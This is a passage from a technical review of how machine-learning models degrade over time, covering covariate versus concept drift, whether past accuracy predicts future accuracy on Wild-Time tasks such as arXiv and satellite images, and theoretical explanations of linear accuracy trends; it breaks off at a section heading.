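Agarwal and Nenkova repeated the experiment with a smaller network that had no pretraining. Its old model fell from 21.8 to 10.1 on the same tweets, while RoBERTa's rose from 67.5 to 77.8. By the same calculation, the later tweets were 12.5 points easier for RoBERTa and 2.1 points easier for the smaller network. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and an oracle accuracy applies only to the kind of model that produced it.

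A single fixed test set can also be unusual. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and the longer tweets of 2018 contain more names, so Agarwal and Nenkova recommend testing every combination of training and test period. Researchers can use such a grid to correct for differences in difficulty between test periods, even without an oracle. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) compares language models trained on single months of news text, scoring each against the average of all the models on the same test month. Every model did best on its own month. Models also did relatively well on the same month in other years, so performance did not depend only on the time gap.

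All these methods need data from the later period, so nobody can calculate in advance how much of a loss will be staleness.

### Covariate drift or concept drift?

Even when a model is clearly stale, the cause could be covariate drift, where new inputs are unlike any in the training data, or concept drift, where old associations become wrong. One way to tell them apart is to compare the model's error rates on inputs that are common in both periods. If the rate is higher in the later period, the relation between input and label must have changed.

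Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a calculation. They train a second classifier to tell past inputs from future ones, and give the most weight to examples that it cannot place. The weighted examples stand in for a shared set of inputs. Suppose the model's error rate is 10% on past data, 14% on the shared inputs with their past labels, 20% on the shared inputs with their future labels, and 29% on future data. The 19-point rise then has three parts:

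1. Four points come from a shift towards familiar but harder inputs, which is covariate drift.
2. Six points come from changed labels on the same kinds of input, which is concept drift.
3. Nine points come from inputs that were rare or absent in the past, which is covariate drift again.

The answer depends on which inputs the researcher includes. In one example, Cai and colleagues compare places instead of times. Their model, which predicts employment from census data, had 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Their calculation attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and the label. They had created that change by leaving out education, which differs between the states and affects employment. When they added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

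They also applied the method to satellite images, with training data from before 2013 and test data from 2016 onwards. The two sets differ in their mix of world regions as well as in time. Since whole images almost never recur, they compared the features that the network computes just before its final decision. With ordinary training, most of the drop in accuracy came from changes in the features. They then trained the network to make past and future features indistinguishable. This time, most of the drop came from a change in the relation between features and labels, and future accuracy was no better. The images and their correct labels were the same both times, so the diagnosis reflects the model's features at least as much as the world.

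The arXiv task has the same problem. Papers on neural network attacks moved from the security category to machine learning, which looks like concept drift when the classifier's only input is the title. The later papers may contain more about training networks and less about security. With the full text as input, that would be a change in the inputs rather than in the rule for labeling them. Or researchers may have begun to file the same kind of paper differently, which would be concept drift even with the full text.

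The growth of machine learning could produce the same change even if nobody wrote or filed papers differently. Suppose 2% of security titles and 0.5% of machine learning titles mention such attacks, and these rates stay fixed. With 1,000 papers in each field, 20 of the 25 matching titles belong to security. If machine learning grows to 8,000 papers, it has 40 of the 60 matching titles, and the best guess for a matching title switches from security to machine learning. As with the politicians' tweets, label drift has become concept drift for a classifier that relies on the phrase. Holzinger and Colletti describe the drift in their arXiv data as label and covariate drift, while the example from Yao and colleagues suggests concept drift.

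A fuller answer would require comparable titles from both periods, and exact repeats are rare. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which develops a related method, also assumes that the inputs overlap, and suggests first converting text and images to a small number of features. The share of the drop attributed to each cause would then depend on those features. The example of neural network attacks makes some concept drift in the titles very likely, but it cannot show how many of the 7.8 points lost on arXiv are due to concept drift.

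## Do models that are better on past data stay better on future data?

The losses described so far are for individual models. A developer choosing between several models also needs to know whether the one with the best past accuracy will still be the best later. The best evidence that the ranking holds comes from tests on satellite images, and the best evidence that it can fail comes from tests on the titles of research papers.

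### A straight line on satellite images

Miller and colleagues trained models on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013 in FMoW-WILDS, the source of Wild-Time's satellite images. They measured past accuracy on 11,327 other images from those years, and future accuracy on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The models ranged from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to deep image networks such as DenseNet. Across 162 models, the line relating past accuracy to future accuracy on the probit scale has an R² of 0.984.

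However, the future score in that fit is accuracy in whichever of five world regions the model does worst, usually Africa, while the past score is average accuracy over the whole world. The two scores therefore cover different places as well as different years. The fit might mostly show that models that do well worldwide also do well in Africa, whatever the year.

Miller and colleagues removed most of that doubt in an appendix, where they repeated the fit with average accuracy over all regions. They did this for the images from 2016 to 2018 and for 19,915 images from 2013 to 2016, and R² was above 0.98 each time. The mix of regions still differs between the periods, but no single region determines the score. Wild-Time's FMoW-Time task uses the same images, so these fits are close to an accuracy line for that task.

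They also checked whether changes in training would move models off the line. They varied the number and depth of the decision trees, the depth of the networks and the learning rate. They cut the training set to as few as 1,000 images and measured each network after each of 70 epochs (passes through the training data). The models moved along the line, with R² staying above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for the worst region.

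Such a line is more useful for choosing between models when their past accuracies are far apart. Miller and colleagues left out models with less than 10% accuracy. If the future accuracies of the rest are spread evenly, on the probit scale, between 10% and 55%, an R² of 0.98 means that a typical model near the top of that range is a little over two points above or below the line. If the slope is also close to 1 and the deviations follow a bell curve, a model that leads by ten points on past images will almost certainly lead on later ones, but a model that leads by one point will do so only about 62% of the time.

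### A trade-off on paper titles

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) set out to show that models that score better on past data can score worse on future data. They suspected that earlier studies had missed such cases because of the models those studies compared. Three of the datasets they used are Wild-Time tasks.

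For each task they took one small model, trained it by several methods with 10 random seeds each, and plotted a dot for every epoch. Besides ordinary training, the methods included:

- class balancing, which shows the model every class equally often
- mixup, which trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels
- selective mixup, which blends only certain pairs, such as two examples of the same class from different years
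- adjusting a finished model's outputs for a change in class proportions.

For hospital readmission they compared only ordinary training, full class balancing, and a milder balancing halfway between the two.

| Task | Model | Relation between past and future scores |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | BERT-tiny, a very small pretrained language model | clear trade-off, both within each method and between methods |
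| Yearbook | Wild-Time's small convolutional network | mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| MIMIC-Readmission | one learned vector per medical code, added up and passed to a linear classifier | mostly positive |

The arXiv result shows that improving accuracy on past data does not reliably improve accuracy on future data. Teney and colleagues conclude that, on this task, past accuracy is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training and for choosing a method.

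Part of Teney and colleagues' evidence for a trade-off is weaker than it looks. In each training run, they highlight the epoch with the highest past accuracy and the epoch with the highest future accuracy. If these epochs differ, the second must have future accuracy at least as high as the first and past accuracy no higher. The two epochs would therefore appear to show a trade-off even if both accuracies only fluctuated at random during training. The differences between methods are better evidence because they don't depend on picking the best epoch by each measure. Teney and colleagues also describe the patterns from scatter plots without giving correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how strong the trade-off is.

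On Yearbook, the exception among the best models matters more than its size suggests, because those are the models that are hard to choose between. Teney and colleagues saw much the same pattern in both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst five-year period.

The readmission result is positive, but it comes from a different model than the one in Wild-Time. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, replaced the original Transformer because it was less accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. That prediction is correct for 77.8% of held-out patients from the training years and 66.5% of later patients. The Transformer's published scores with ordinary training are 73.0% and 61.3%.

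The constant answer's accuracy falls 11.3 points between the periods, and the Transformer's falls 11.7. Nearly all of the published drop on this task could therefore be label drift, without any change in medicine or in how hospitals keep records. Accuracy is also a bad way to rank models here, because it puts the constant answer, which ignores patient data, ahead of the Transformer in both periods. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad therefore switched to AUC.

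### How both results can be right

Miller and colleagues compare many types of model over a wide range of accuracy, while Teney and colleagues compare versions of one small model on each task, which usually differ much less in accuracy. Past and future accuracy can have a strong positive correlation across a wide range and a negative one within a narrow part of it, as these nine invented models show. Each cell gives past accuracy and then future accuracy, in per cent.

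| Type of model | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 19 → 17 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 15 |
| Medium | 39 → 35 | 40 → 34 | 41 → 33 |
| Strong | 59 → 53 | 60 → 52 | 61 → 51 |

A straight line through all nine dots has an R² of 0.99 in plain percentages, slightly higher than the satellite fit. But within each type, the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some point in training) with the best past accuracy has the worst future accuracy. Past accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing between types, but not for deciding when to stop training the strong type.

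The satellite study did include checkpoints, and they stayed close to the line. This makes a large trade-off during training unlikely on this task, but a small one is still possible. Accuracy rises so much between the first epoch and the seventieth that a reversal of about a point in the last few epochs would barely change R².

Teney and colleagues use the tumour slides from several hospitals, a dataset that is not split by time, to show the effect of model choice. They started with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each with 10 more seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 models. To cover more possibilities, they trained another 24,000 last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty when members of a group relied on the same image features.

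Among models built on the same starting network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose. In the larger collection, it often rose first and then fell. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten starting networks and kept only the ordinarily trained models with 10 epochs of training, the downward trend disappeared. These models had almost the same accuracy at the familiar hospitals but very different accuracy at the new one, so the dots formed a nearly vertical line. Both plots are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would conclude that past accuracy doesn't help predict accuracy at the new hospital, and would miss that in many cases higher past accuracy goes with lower accuracy there.

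Miller and colleagues also tested models on the tumour slides, and they too found no precise line. Their results also depend on the choice of checkpoint. With accuracies averaged over ten runs of each model, R² was 0.39 when they trained every model to the end and 0.77 when they kept the epoch with the best score on familiar hospitals. Two studies of the same data can therefore disagree about how closely accuracies follow a line if they pick checkpoints by different rules.

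Many studies tune every model for the best accuracy on past data and only then measure its accuracy on future data. If models with slightly lower past accuracy sometimes do better on future data, these studies have discarded the models that would show it. Yao and colleagues tuned their Wild-Time models on the training years alone, as a real developer would have to, so the published scores are poor evidence of whether there is a trade-off between past and future accuracy.

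Even where a trade-off exists, it doesn't give the developer a better rule for choosing a model. Some models with lower past scores will do better later, but the developer can't tell from the trade-off which ones. Most ways of lowering a model's past accuracy, such as removing half its training data, will probably lower its future accuracy too.

The choice of past test set matters as much as the choice of models. Miller and colleagues tried two versions of a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The cameras shoot in bursts, so the random split in the first version put near-identical frames of the same animal into both the training set and the held-out set. Many models then had high held-out scores but very different scores on photographs from new cameras. The second version separated the training and held-out photographs by date, and the relation between the two scores became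 much clearer, with an R² of 0.88 for pretrained models. A model can score well on near-copies by memorizing the training photographs, which helps little on new data. The satellite images avoid this problem because the held-out images show different places from the training images.

### Class proportions and the arXiv trade-off

Several of the methods on the arXiv task change the class proportions in the training data, which could create a trade-off without changing what the model learns about the wording of titles.

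Suppose one title in five fits categories A and B equally well. Two-thirds of the papers with such titles belong to A in past data, and two-thirds belong to B in future data. A model that always chooses A for these titles gets 13.3 percentage points of its accuracy from them on past data and 6.7 on future data. A model that always chooses B gets 6.7 points on past data and 13.3 on future data. If the two models give the same answers for all other titles, the model that chooses B will be 6.7 points less accurate on past data and 6.7 points more accurate on future data.

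Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad found strong evidence that class proportions affect future accuracy on arXiv. They trained models on a random tenth of the dataset, using many rules for selecting training examples. Some rules kept the class proportions the same, and others changed them by different amounts. Across the rules, accuracy in every test period was higher when the training proportions were closer to those in the test years. The researchers then trained a model with the test years' actual class proportions, which a real developer would not have, and its accuracy was close to the value predicted from this pattern.

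Fully balancing the training data, so that the model sees all 172 categories equally often, gave very low future accuracy. This is because the category proportions in the test years are much closer to those in the training years than to equal. Full balancing probably hurts past accuracy for the same reason. If so, it adds to the positive relation between past and future accuracy, and any trade-off due to class proportions must come from milder corrections. One milder correction, drawing equally from each year, gives recent years with few papers as much weight as years with many, and it did much better than full balancing.

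Class proportions can't explain all of the arXiv trade-off, however. The best evidence comes from Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad's experiments with selective mixup, which selects pairs of examples and blends them. They also trained models on the selected pairs without blending, which kept the class proportions the same. These models had much better past accuracy but worse future accuracy than the models trained with blending. The results are averages over nine seeds, with the epoch chosen by past accuracy, so they don't have the problem of the highlighted dots.

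Teney and colleagues also report a trade-off between epochs of the same method, where the class proportions in training stay fixed. Label drift could still contribute to this trade-off, because a model might fit the old proportions more closely the longer it trains. One could test this directly by reweighting the future titles so that each category is as common as it was in the past, then plotting the same models again. Any remaining trade-off would have to come from something other than label drift.

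On Yearbook, the ranking of training methods on future data depended on which way the class proportions drifted. The ratio of male to female portraits becomes more even over the decades, which favours methods that balance the classes. When Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad swapped the periods, training on later portraits and testing on earlier ones, the methods that had helped before made performance worse. The methods' advantage also reversed in the original order on the first two test periods, where the classes are less even than in the training data. The class proportions in arXiv and MIMIC-Readmission also become more even over time, so rankings of training methods on those tasks may depend on the direction of drift too.

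### Do the benchmarks make the line look too reliable?

Two papers from 2025 question what accuracy lines on standard benchmarks mean. Both objections are relevant to the satellite result, though neither is specifically about time.

The first is about spurious correlations, cues such as hair length in the yearbooks that accompany the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A model that relies on them should have high past accuracy and low future accuracy, which would break the linear relationship between the two. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that popular benchmarks show a linear relationship because their test sets contain no changes that make those cues harmful. Ordinary training often does best on such benchmarks, so they are a poor test of methods meant to protect against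 spurious cues.

This is a stronger objection to comparing robustness methods than to using past accuracy to choose a model. A developer who wants to classify next year's satellite images needs a test set that resembles those images, whether or not it contains harmful changes. If few cues turned harmful between 2012 and 2016, past accuracy was a good guide for those years. But the objection does limit how far the result extends. A straight line on satellite images is no reason to expect one on a task where cues do turn harmful, such as predicting a news category from the names of companies and politicians.

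The second objection is that averages can hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a strong linear relation can result from pooling very different test examples. Its method, OODSelect, searches a test set for groups of examples on which the positive relation fails, and it found such groups in several widely used benchmarks. Searching enough images will turn up some of these groups by chance, but chance is a less convincing explanation when the examples in a group are also similar in meaning, as they were here.

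For the satellite images, the worst-region score is a partial check. It covers one difficult group, where past and future scores still fall close to a line, but it doesn't separate the 62 types of land and building use. Models could rank differently on road bridges than on all images together, so a developer who only needs to find road bridges would have to test the models on images of road bridges.

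The relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data can also be curved or negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relation between accuracies on different groups within a dataset when spurious correlations are present. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative. In its simplest example with wrong labels, adding training data raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on changed data. In the satellite models, by contrast, more training data raised both accuracies along the same line.

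### Language models change places on the same titles

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open language models on 12 dated collections, including the whole arXiv dataset. On arXiv, they gave each model a paper's title and a list of 172 categories and asked it to pick one, without training it on the task. They scored the models separately on each year from 2007 to 2022.

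All 19 models are newer than the titles, so no training cutoff separates past from future here. The experiment tests whether a model's results on older titles predict its results on newer ones. For each year from 2012 on, Thomas and colleagues picked the model with the best average over all earlier years, which was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B all 11 times. In 10 of those years, the best model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, run in the mode where it reasons before answering.

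Llama kept the higher average for so long because of its early lead. By 2022 the average covered 15 years, and Qwen had been the best model in at least nine of them. Llama was still ahead, so its lead in the early years must have been larger than Qwen's typical lead later.

Neither model changed during the test, so the ranking reversed because the titles and their categories changed. Thomas and colleagues also found reversals between larger and smaller models in one family, and between the same models with and without an initial reasoning step. They describe the arXiv case as the most severe failure of its kind in their analysis, so it shows how wrong an old ranking can be but is not evidence of how often this happens.

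arXiv is now the Wild-Time task with the most evidence against a stable ranking, from two quite different sets of models. It still lacks the experiment that produced the satellite line, in which many kinds of classifier learn from titles up to 2016 and then face later ones. The Yearbook results of Teney and colleagues come from a single small network, although Holzinger and Colletti compare several architectures there for different training cutoffs. None of the studies described here fits an accuracy line to HuffPost or MIMIC-Mortality. HuffPost would be an especially useful test, because its headlines depend so heavily on names and events that go out of date.

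## Why would the relation be a straight line, and what would break it?

Classical learning theory gives no reason to expect a straight-line relation between past and future accuracy. As Miller and colleagues point out, it only limits how far a model's future accuracy can be from its past accuracy, given some measure of distance between the past and future data distributions. If that limit is 20 points, a model with 75% past accuracy could score anything from 55% to 95% later, and ten such models could rank in any order. A straight line requires stronger assumptions about the data or the models, and it could fail if any of those assumptions is false.

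### A model with two classes

Miller and colleagues derive the line from a simple model of the data. Each input x is a list of d numbers, called features, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The average input is μ in the first class and −μ in the second, and within each class every feature follows a bell curve around its average with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, one per feature, and predicts +1 when the weighted sum θ·x is positive and −1 when it is negative.

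The past accuracy of any such classifier follows in three steps:

1. Over random examples, y × (θ·x) follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
2. The classifier is right when this quantity is positive, which has probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).
3. The probit of past accuracy is therefore θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), the ratio of signal to noise in the weighted sum.

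Now the averages and the noise change:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

The number α stretches or shrinks the old difference between the classes, and γ does the same to the noise. Δ is a random direction of length 1 in which a new difference appears, and β is the size of that difference. Putting μ′ and σ′ into step 3 gives

Φ⁻¹(future accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(past accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. The second term differs between classifiers but is usually small. With many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d.

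The theorem puts a limit on the second term. If θ does not depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − p,

|Φ⁻¹(future accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(past accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/p) / d).

In the paper's simulation, d is 100,000, σ is about 0.032, α is 0.7, β is 0.5 and γ is 1. These values give a slope of 0.7, a typical deviation of 0.05, and a limit of 0.14 for p = 0.05. A model with 90% past accuracy should score about 81.5% later, and almost certainly between 78% and 85%. For the limit to cover N models at once, 2/p becomes 2N/p, which raises the limit to only 0.20 for a hundred models.

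A classifier trained only on past data meets the theorem's condition because its training doesn't depend on Δ. The stronger assumption is that the drift has a random direction. Drift in a feature that many classifiers use, such as hair length in the yearbooks, can make θ·Δ large. If all the models rely on the feature equally, they lose the same amount on the probit scale, so the line has the same slope but a nonzero intercept. If they rely on it to different degrees, the dots scatter.

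### The same line over time

Miller and colleagues compare two fixed distributions and do not include time. As a hypothetical extension, suppose the difference between the classes shrinks by 5% a year from its value in the old data, while the noise stays the same. After h years, α = 0.95^h and γ = 1, so the slope of the accuracy line is 0.95^h.

To see what happens to R², some scatter is needed too. Assume that the models' past accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the probit scale, and that their deviations from the line have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every year. Then

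R² = (slope × 0.4)² / ((slope × 0.4)² + 0.1²).

| Years after training | Slope | Model with 95% past accuracy | Model with 85% past accuracy | R² | Chance that a 95% model still beats a 94% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 94.1% | 83.8% | 0.94 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 83.8% | 73.3% | 0.85 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 72.2% | 64.5% | 0.67 | 59% |

The two accuracy columns do not account for the scatter. The line flattens, but the order of the models on it stays the same because multiplying by a positive number preserves order. The stronger model loses more over 20 years (22.8 points versus 20.5) but is still almost eight points ahead.

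R² falls even though the scatter is the same every year, because the models' accuracies move closer together and the same scatter becomes a larger part of the remaining variation. A drop from 0.94 to 0.67 therefore doesn't show that some models have started to age faster than others. After 20 years, though, picking the better of two nearly tied models is not much more reliable than chance, if their deviations are independent, as the last column assumes. The 95% model would still beat the 85% model about 94% of the time. Keeping the scatter fixed is also optimistic, because if β grows over the years, the scatter grows too and R² falls faster.

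The slope is 0.95^h whether or not retraining would help. If β is zero, the classes overlap more each year, so even a new model would be less accurate. If a new difference grows as the old one fades, with β² = (1 − α²)‖μ‖², the classes stay about as far apart as before, and a model trained on later data could do as well as ever.

### What makes models change places

In this illustration, every feature fades at the same rate. If some features fade faster, the models that rely on those features lose more accuracy, and the ranking can change.

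In an invented example, model A gets 0.8 on the probit scale from stable features and 0.8 from fading ones, for a total of 1.6, or 94.5% accuracy. Model B gets 1.2 from stable features and 0.2 from fading ones, for a total of 1.4, or 91.9%. If the fading part shrinks by 5% a year, B overtakes A after about eight years. After 20 years, A is at 86.1% and B at 89.8%. A developer could not have foreseen this reversal from the two past accuracies alone.

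Teney and colleagues prove a related result for models that predict a number y instead of a class. The stable features determine y by the same rule in both periods, apart from some noise. Each unstable feature is a copy of y with noise added, and the amount of noise differs between the periods. The model uses a chosen set of features, with the weights that minimise average squared error on past data. Adding an unstable feature always lowers past error, and it raises future error if the feature's noise changes enough.

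An example with one stable and one unstable feature shows how much is enough. Let y = x + e, where the stable feature x and the noise e are independent and each have variance 1. A model that uses only x has an average squared error of 1 in both periods. Suppose the model also uses an unstable feature z, which in the past data equals y plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The best prediction from past data is then 0.2x + 0.8z, and the error on past data falls from 1 to 0.2.

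If the variance of the noise in z later changes to v, the future error is 0.04 + 0.64v. At v = 1 the error is 0.68, and the model still predicts more accurately with z than without it. Above v = 1.5 it would predict more accurately without z, and at v = 4 the error is 2.6. If z became less noisy, future error would fall, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

The theorem assumes that every selected feature has some relation to y, that the noise terms are independent and symmetric, and that the model has the ideal weights for past data. In practice, finding those weights takes a lot of data. The theorem's printed formulas have the errors with and without the extra feature in the wrong order, but the proof gives the result as described. The theorem shows that a trade-off is possible even in a very simple setting, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is common.

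Larger models can show the same trade-off. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), stronger or easier-to-learn spurious features made models rely on them more and lowered error on familiar data. When the spurious features were no longer related to the real ones, models that relied on them more had a higher minimum error.

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test set reliably shows whether a model depends on unstable features if their relation to the label either reverses or becomes noisy enough. The relation could become noisy if, for example, a company's name that once indicated Business in news headlines started to appear in every category.

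Even then, the models' ranking changes only if they differ in how much they rely on the unstable feature. Ten classifiers that rely equally on the company's name will get worse together, and past accuracy may still rank them correctly.

### Other ways to break the line

The Gaussian model also predicts that the straight-line relation will fail when noise affects some features more than others. Miller and colleagues simulate 500 features. Ten are quiet, with a variance of 1/200, and the rest are noisy, with a variance of 1/2. The shift adds noise of variance 1/8 to every feature, which multiplies the variance of the quiet features by 26 and that of the noisy ones by only 1.25.

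With these settings, the best classifier using only the quiet features would have about 97.7% past accuracy and 65% future accuracy. The best one using only the noisy features would go from 91.9% to 89.5%. The extra noise carries no information about the classes and doesn't shift examples toward either one, yet it reverses the ranking of the two classifiers. A new satellite camera could have this effect if it blurred details that had always been sharp.

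Miller and colleagues tested the prediction on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. When they added equally strong, independent noise to every pixel, the line fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that the pattern of noise affects how well the line fits for real images and nonlinear models, although neither kind of noise resembles the way data changes over time.

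Pretraining is a second predicted cause of departures from the line. If the pretraining data contain information about Δ, θ is no longer independent of Δ, and the model can end up above the line. In a simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution closer to the future one. Future accuracy rose, past accuracy fell, and models trained with the same amount of extra data fell roughly on their own line. A language model that has read text from 2020 might have the same advantage on headlines from 2018, even if its labelled training headlines stop in 2015.

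The theorem also fails when the drift responds to the models, as when spammers reword their messages to get past current filters. In the simulation, a small shift aimed at one classifier lowered its accuracy by about 0.47 on the probit scale, more than nine times the typical random deviation.

Wrong labels can break the line too. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they tied the type of land use to the region. They also corrupted the training labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on the changed data. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when the networks had not fully memorised the noisy labels.

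In their explanation, memorising wrong labels makes a classifier put weight on many irrelevant features. If a shift moves those features against their weights on average, the many small effects add up. For linear classifiers whose decisions are not too clear-cut before the shift, they prove that the probability of error on an example the classifier previously got right is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows roughly in proportion to the number of irrelevant features in use.

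In these experiments, the unstable link between region and land use did not reverse the relation without the wrong labels. This is compatible with the theorem of Teney and colleagues, which requires a large enough change in the unstable feature.

Finally, the mix of groups in the data can change. *Accuracy on the Curve*, by Liang, Mao and colleagues, trained 500 models per dataset on data with, for example, 90% of examples from a majority group and 10% from a minority, then tested them on an even mix. If one model scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority, its accuracy is 87% on the old mix and 75% on the new one. A second model that scores 95% and 45% drops from 90% to 70%. The second model does better on the old mix because the minority makes up only 10% of it. The paper found that the relation was more curved when the training data had stronger spurious correlations, and that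 for some models gains on the majority came with losses on the minority.

### Many classes and nonlinear models

The Gaussian theorem covers linear classifiers on data with two equally common classes. In simulations, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line, but nobody has proved that they must. The line in the satellite data comes mostly from deep networks, and the task has 62 classes, so the theorem does not directly explain that line.

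The theorem's line also has no intercept, so a model with 50% accuracy stays at 50%. That makes sense for two classes, where guessing scores 50%, but not for arXiv's 172 categories. With ordinary training, accuracy on arXiv fell from 53.8% to 45.9%, and a line with a positive slope and no intercept cannot take a model from above 50% to below it.

Recht and colleagues had earlier proposed a model that does allow an intercept. Each image has a hardness, each classifier has a skill, and the classifier is more likely to be right when its skill is high compared with the hardness. If hardness follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, and the chance of being right is Φ(skill − hardness), then

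Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (skill − m) / √(1 + v).

If m or v changes, accuracy is still a linear function of skill, so past and future accuracy lie on a line, usually with a nonzero intercept. This holds for any number of classes, but it assumes that classifiers keep their ranking, because with only one kind of skill, no classifier can be better than another on old images and worse on new ones.

The relation can also be a straight line in error itself, without the probit transform. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) analysed networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. They let the networks and the dataset grow without limit, with more hidden units than training examples and no explicit penalty on large weights. In this limit, as the number of hidden units varies, squared error on changed inputs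 is an exact linear function of squared error on familiar inputs. For harder shifts the slope is at least 1, so reducing error on past data reduces error on future data by at least as much.

Their result holds even when the variances of the features change unevenly, a change that broke the line in Miller and colleagues' simulation. The line probably holds here because these networks differ only in size, while the simulated classifiers also differed in how much they relied on the quiet features. The result requires the rule linking inputs to outputs to stay fixed, so it does not cover concept drift, and the line fails for networks with too few hidden units.

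Mania and Sra's *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* bases its explanation on the observation that better classifiers get right nearly everything that weaker ones do. It doesn't assume bell curves or linear models. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the share of images that only the less accurate model got right was below 9%, and in 76% of pairs it was below 5%.

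Imagine three models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy, each of which gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The images that at least one model gets right fall into three groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the best two get right, and 10% that only the best one gets right. If the two smaller groups grow or shrink by the same factor on new data, the three models stay exactly on a line when new accuracy is plotted against old. If the groups instead become 50%, 40% and 0%, the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two. Similarity between the models therefore doesn't guarantee a line, and the change in the data must also be mild. For the ImageNet change, Mania and Sra calculate that three such models would lie within about four points of a line even if the stronger ones missed a few images that the weaker ones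 got right.

The same counting shows what it takes to reverse the ranking of any two classifiers. Suppose only the stronger model is right on 8% of past examples and only the weaker is right on 3%, so the stronger leads by five points. The weaker model moves ahead only if its group becomes more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as common relative to the other. If the groups are 5% and 4%, the lead is one point, and any factor above 1.25 is enough.

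Mania and Sra checked their conditions on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, not on data split by time. They also leave open why models are so similar, which could be because of the shared training data or the kinds of model in use. They suspect models trained on different data are the most likely to fall off the line.

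## How does the relation change as the time gap grows?

If the differences between the classes fade steadily, the accuracy line should flatten with every year after training, and past accuracy should become a weaker guide to which of two similar models is better. Testing this requires many models and many time gaps. Holzinger and Colletti ran the most suitable experiment, although they ran it to find out which kinds of network lose the least accuracy over time.

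### A separate model for every cutoff

They divide each dataset into periods and, for each period i, train a fresh copy of each model on the data through period i. M(i, j) is that model's score in period j. The past score is the average of M(i, i), measured on the 30% of period i that they kept out of training. The future score is the average of every M(i, j) with j later than i.

For the yearbook portraits there are 104 yearly periods between 1905 and 2013, and 21 models. Twelve learn from the portraits alone and come in four kinds, each in a small, medium and large size:

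- plain networks, which treat the image as a list of pixels with no spatial arrangement
- convolutional networks, which look for local patterns anywhere in the image
- residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers
- vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another.

The other nine are frozen pretrained encoders, each topped with a simple classifier trained on the portraits. The table shows eight of the 21 models, with scores averaged over five random seeds. The figures can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

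| Model | Past | Future | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.8 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Large residual network | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 |
| Medium plain network | 85.7 | 73.0 | 12.7 |
| ConvNeXt (frozen) | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 |
| Medium vision transformer | 76.2 | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| CLIP (frozen) | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 |
| Small plain network | 69.3 | 62.3 | 7.1 |
| DINOv3 (frozen) | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 |

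Holzinger and Colletti conclude that past accuracy neither guarantees nor predicts robustness over time. They explain the pattern by arguing that convolutional networks rely on the local details that best separate boys from girls in the training years, and that those details go out of date first. In maps of which pixels affect the decision, extending the training data from 1950 to 1970 narrows the large convolutional network's focus to the eyes, while the large plain network uses the whole frame. The maps don't show that the area around the eyes changes faster than the rest of the portrait.

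### Past accuracy predicts both the loss and the ranking

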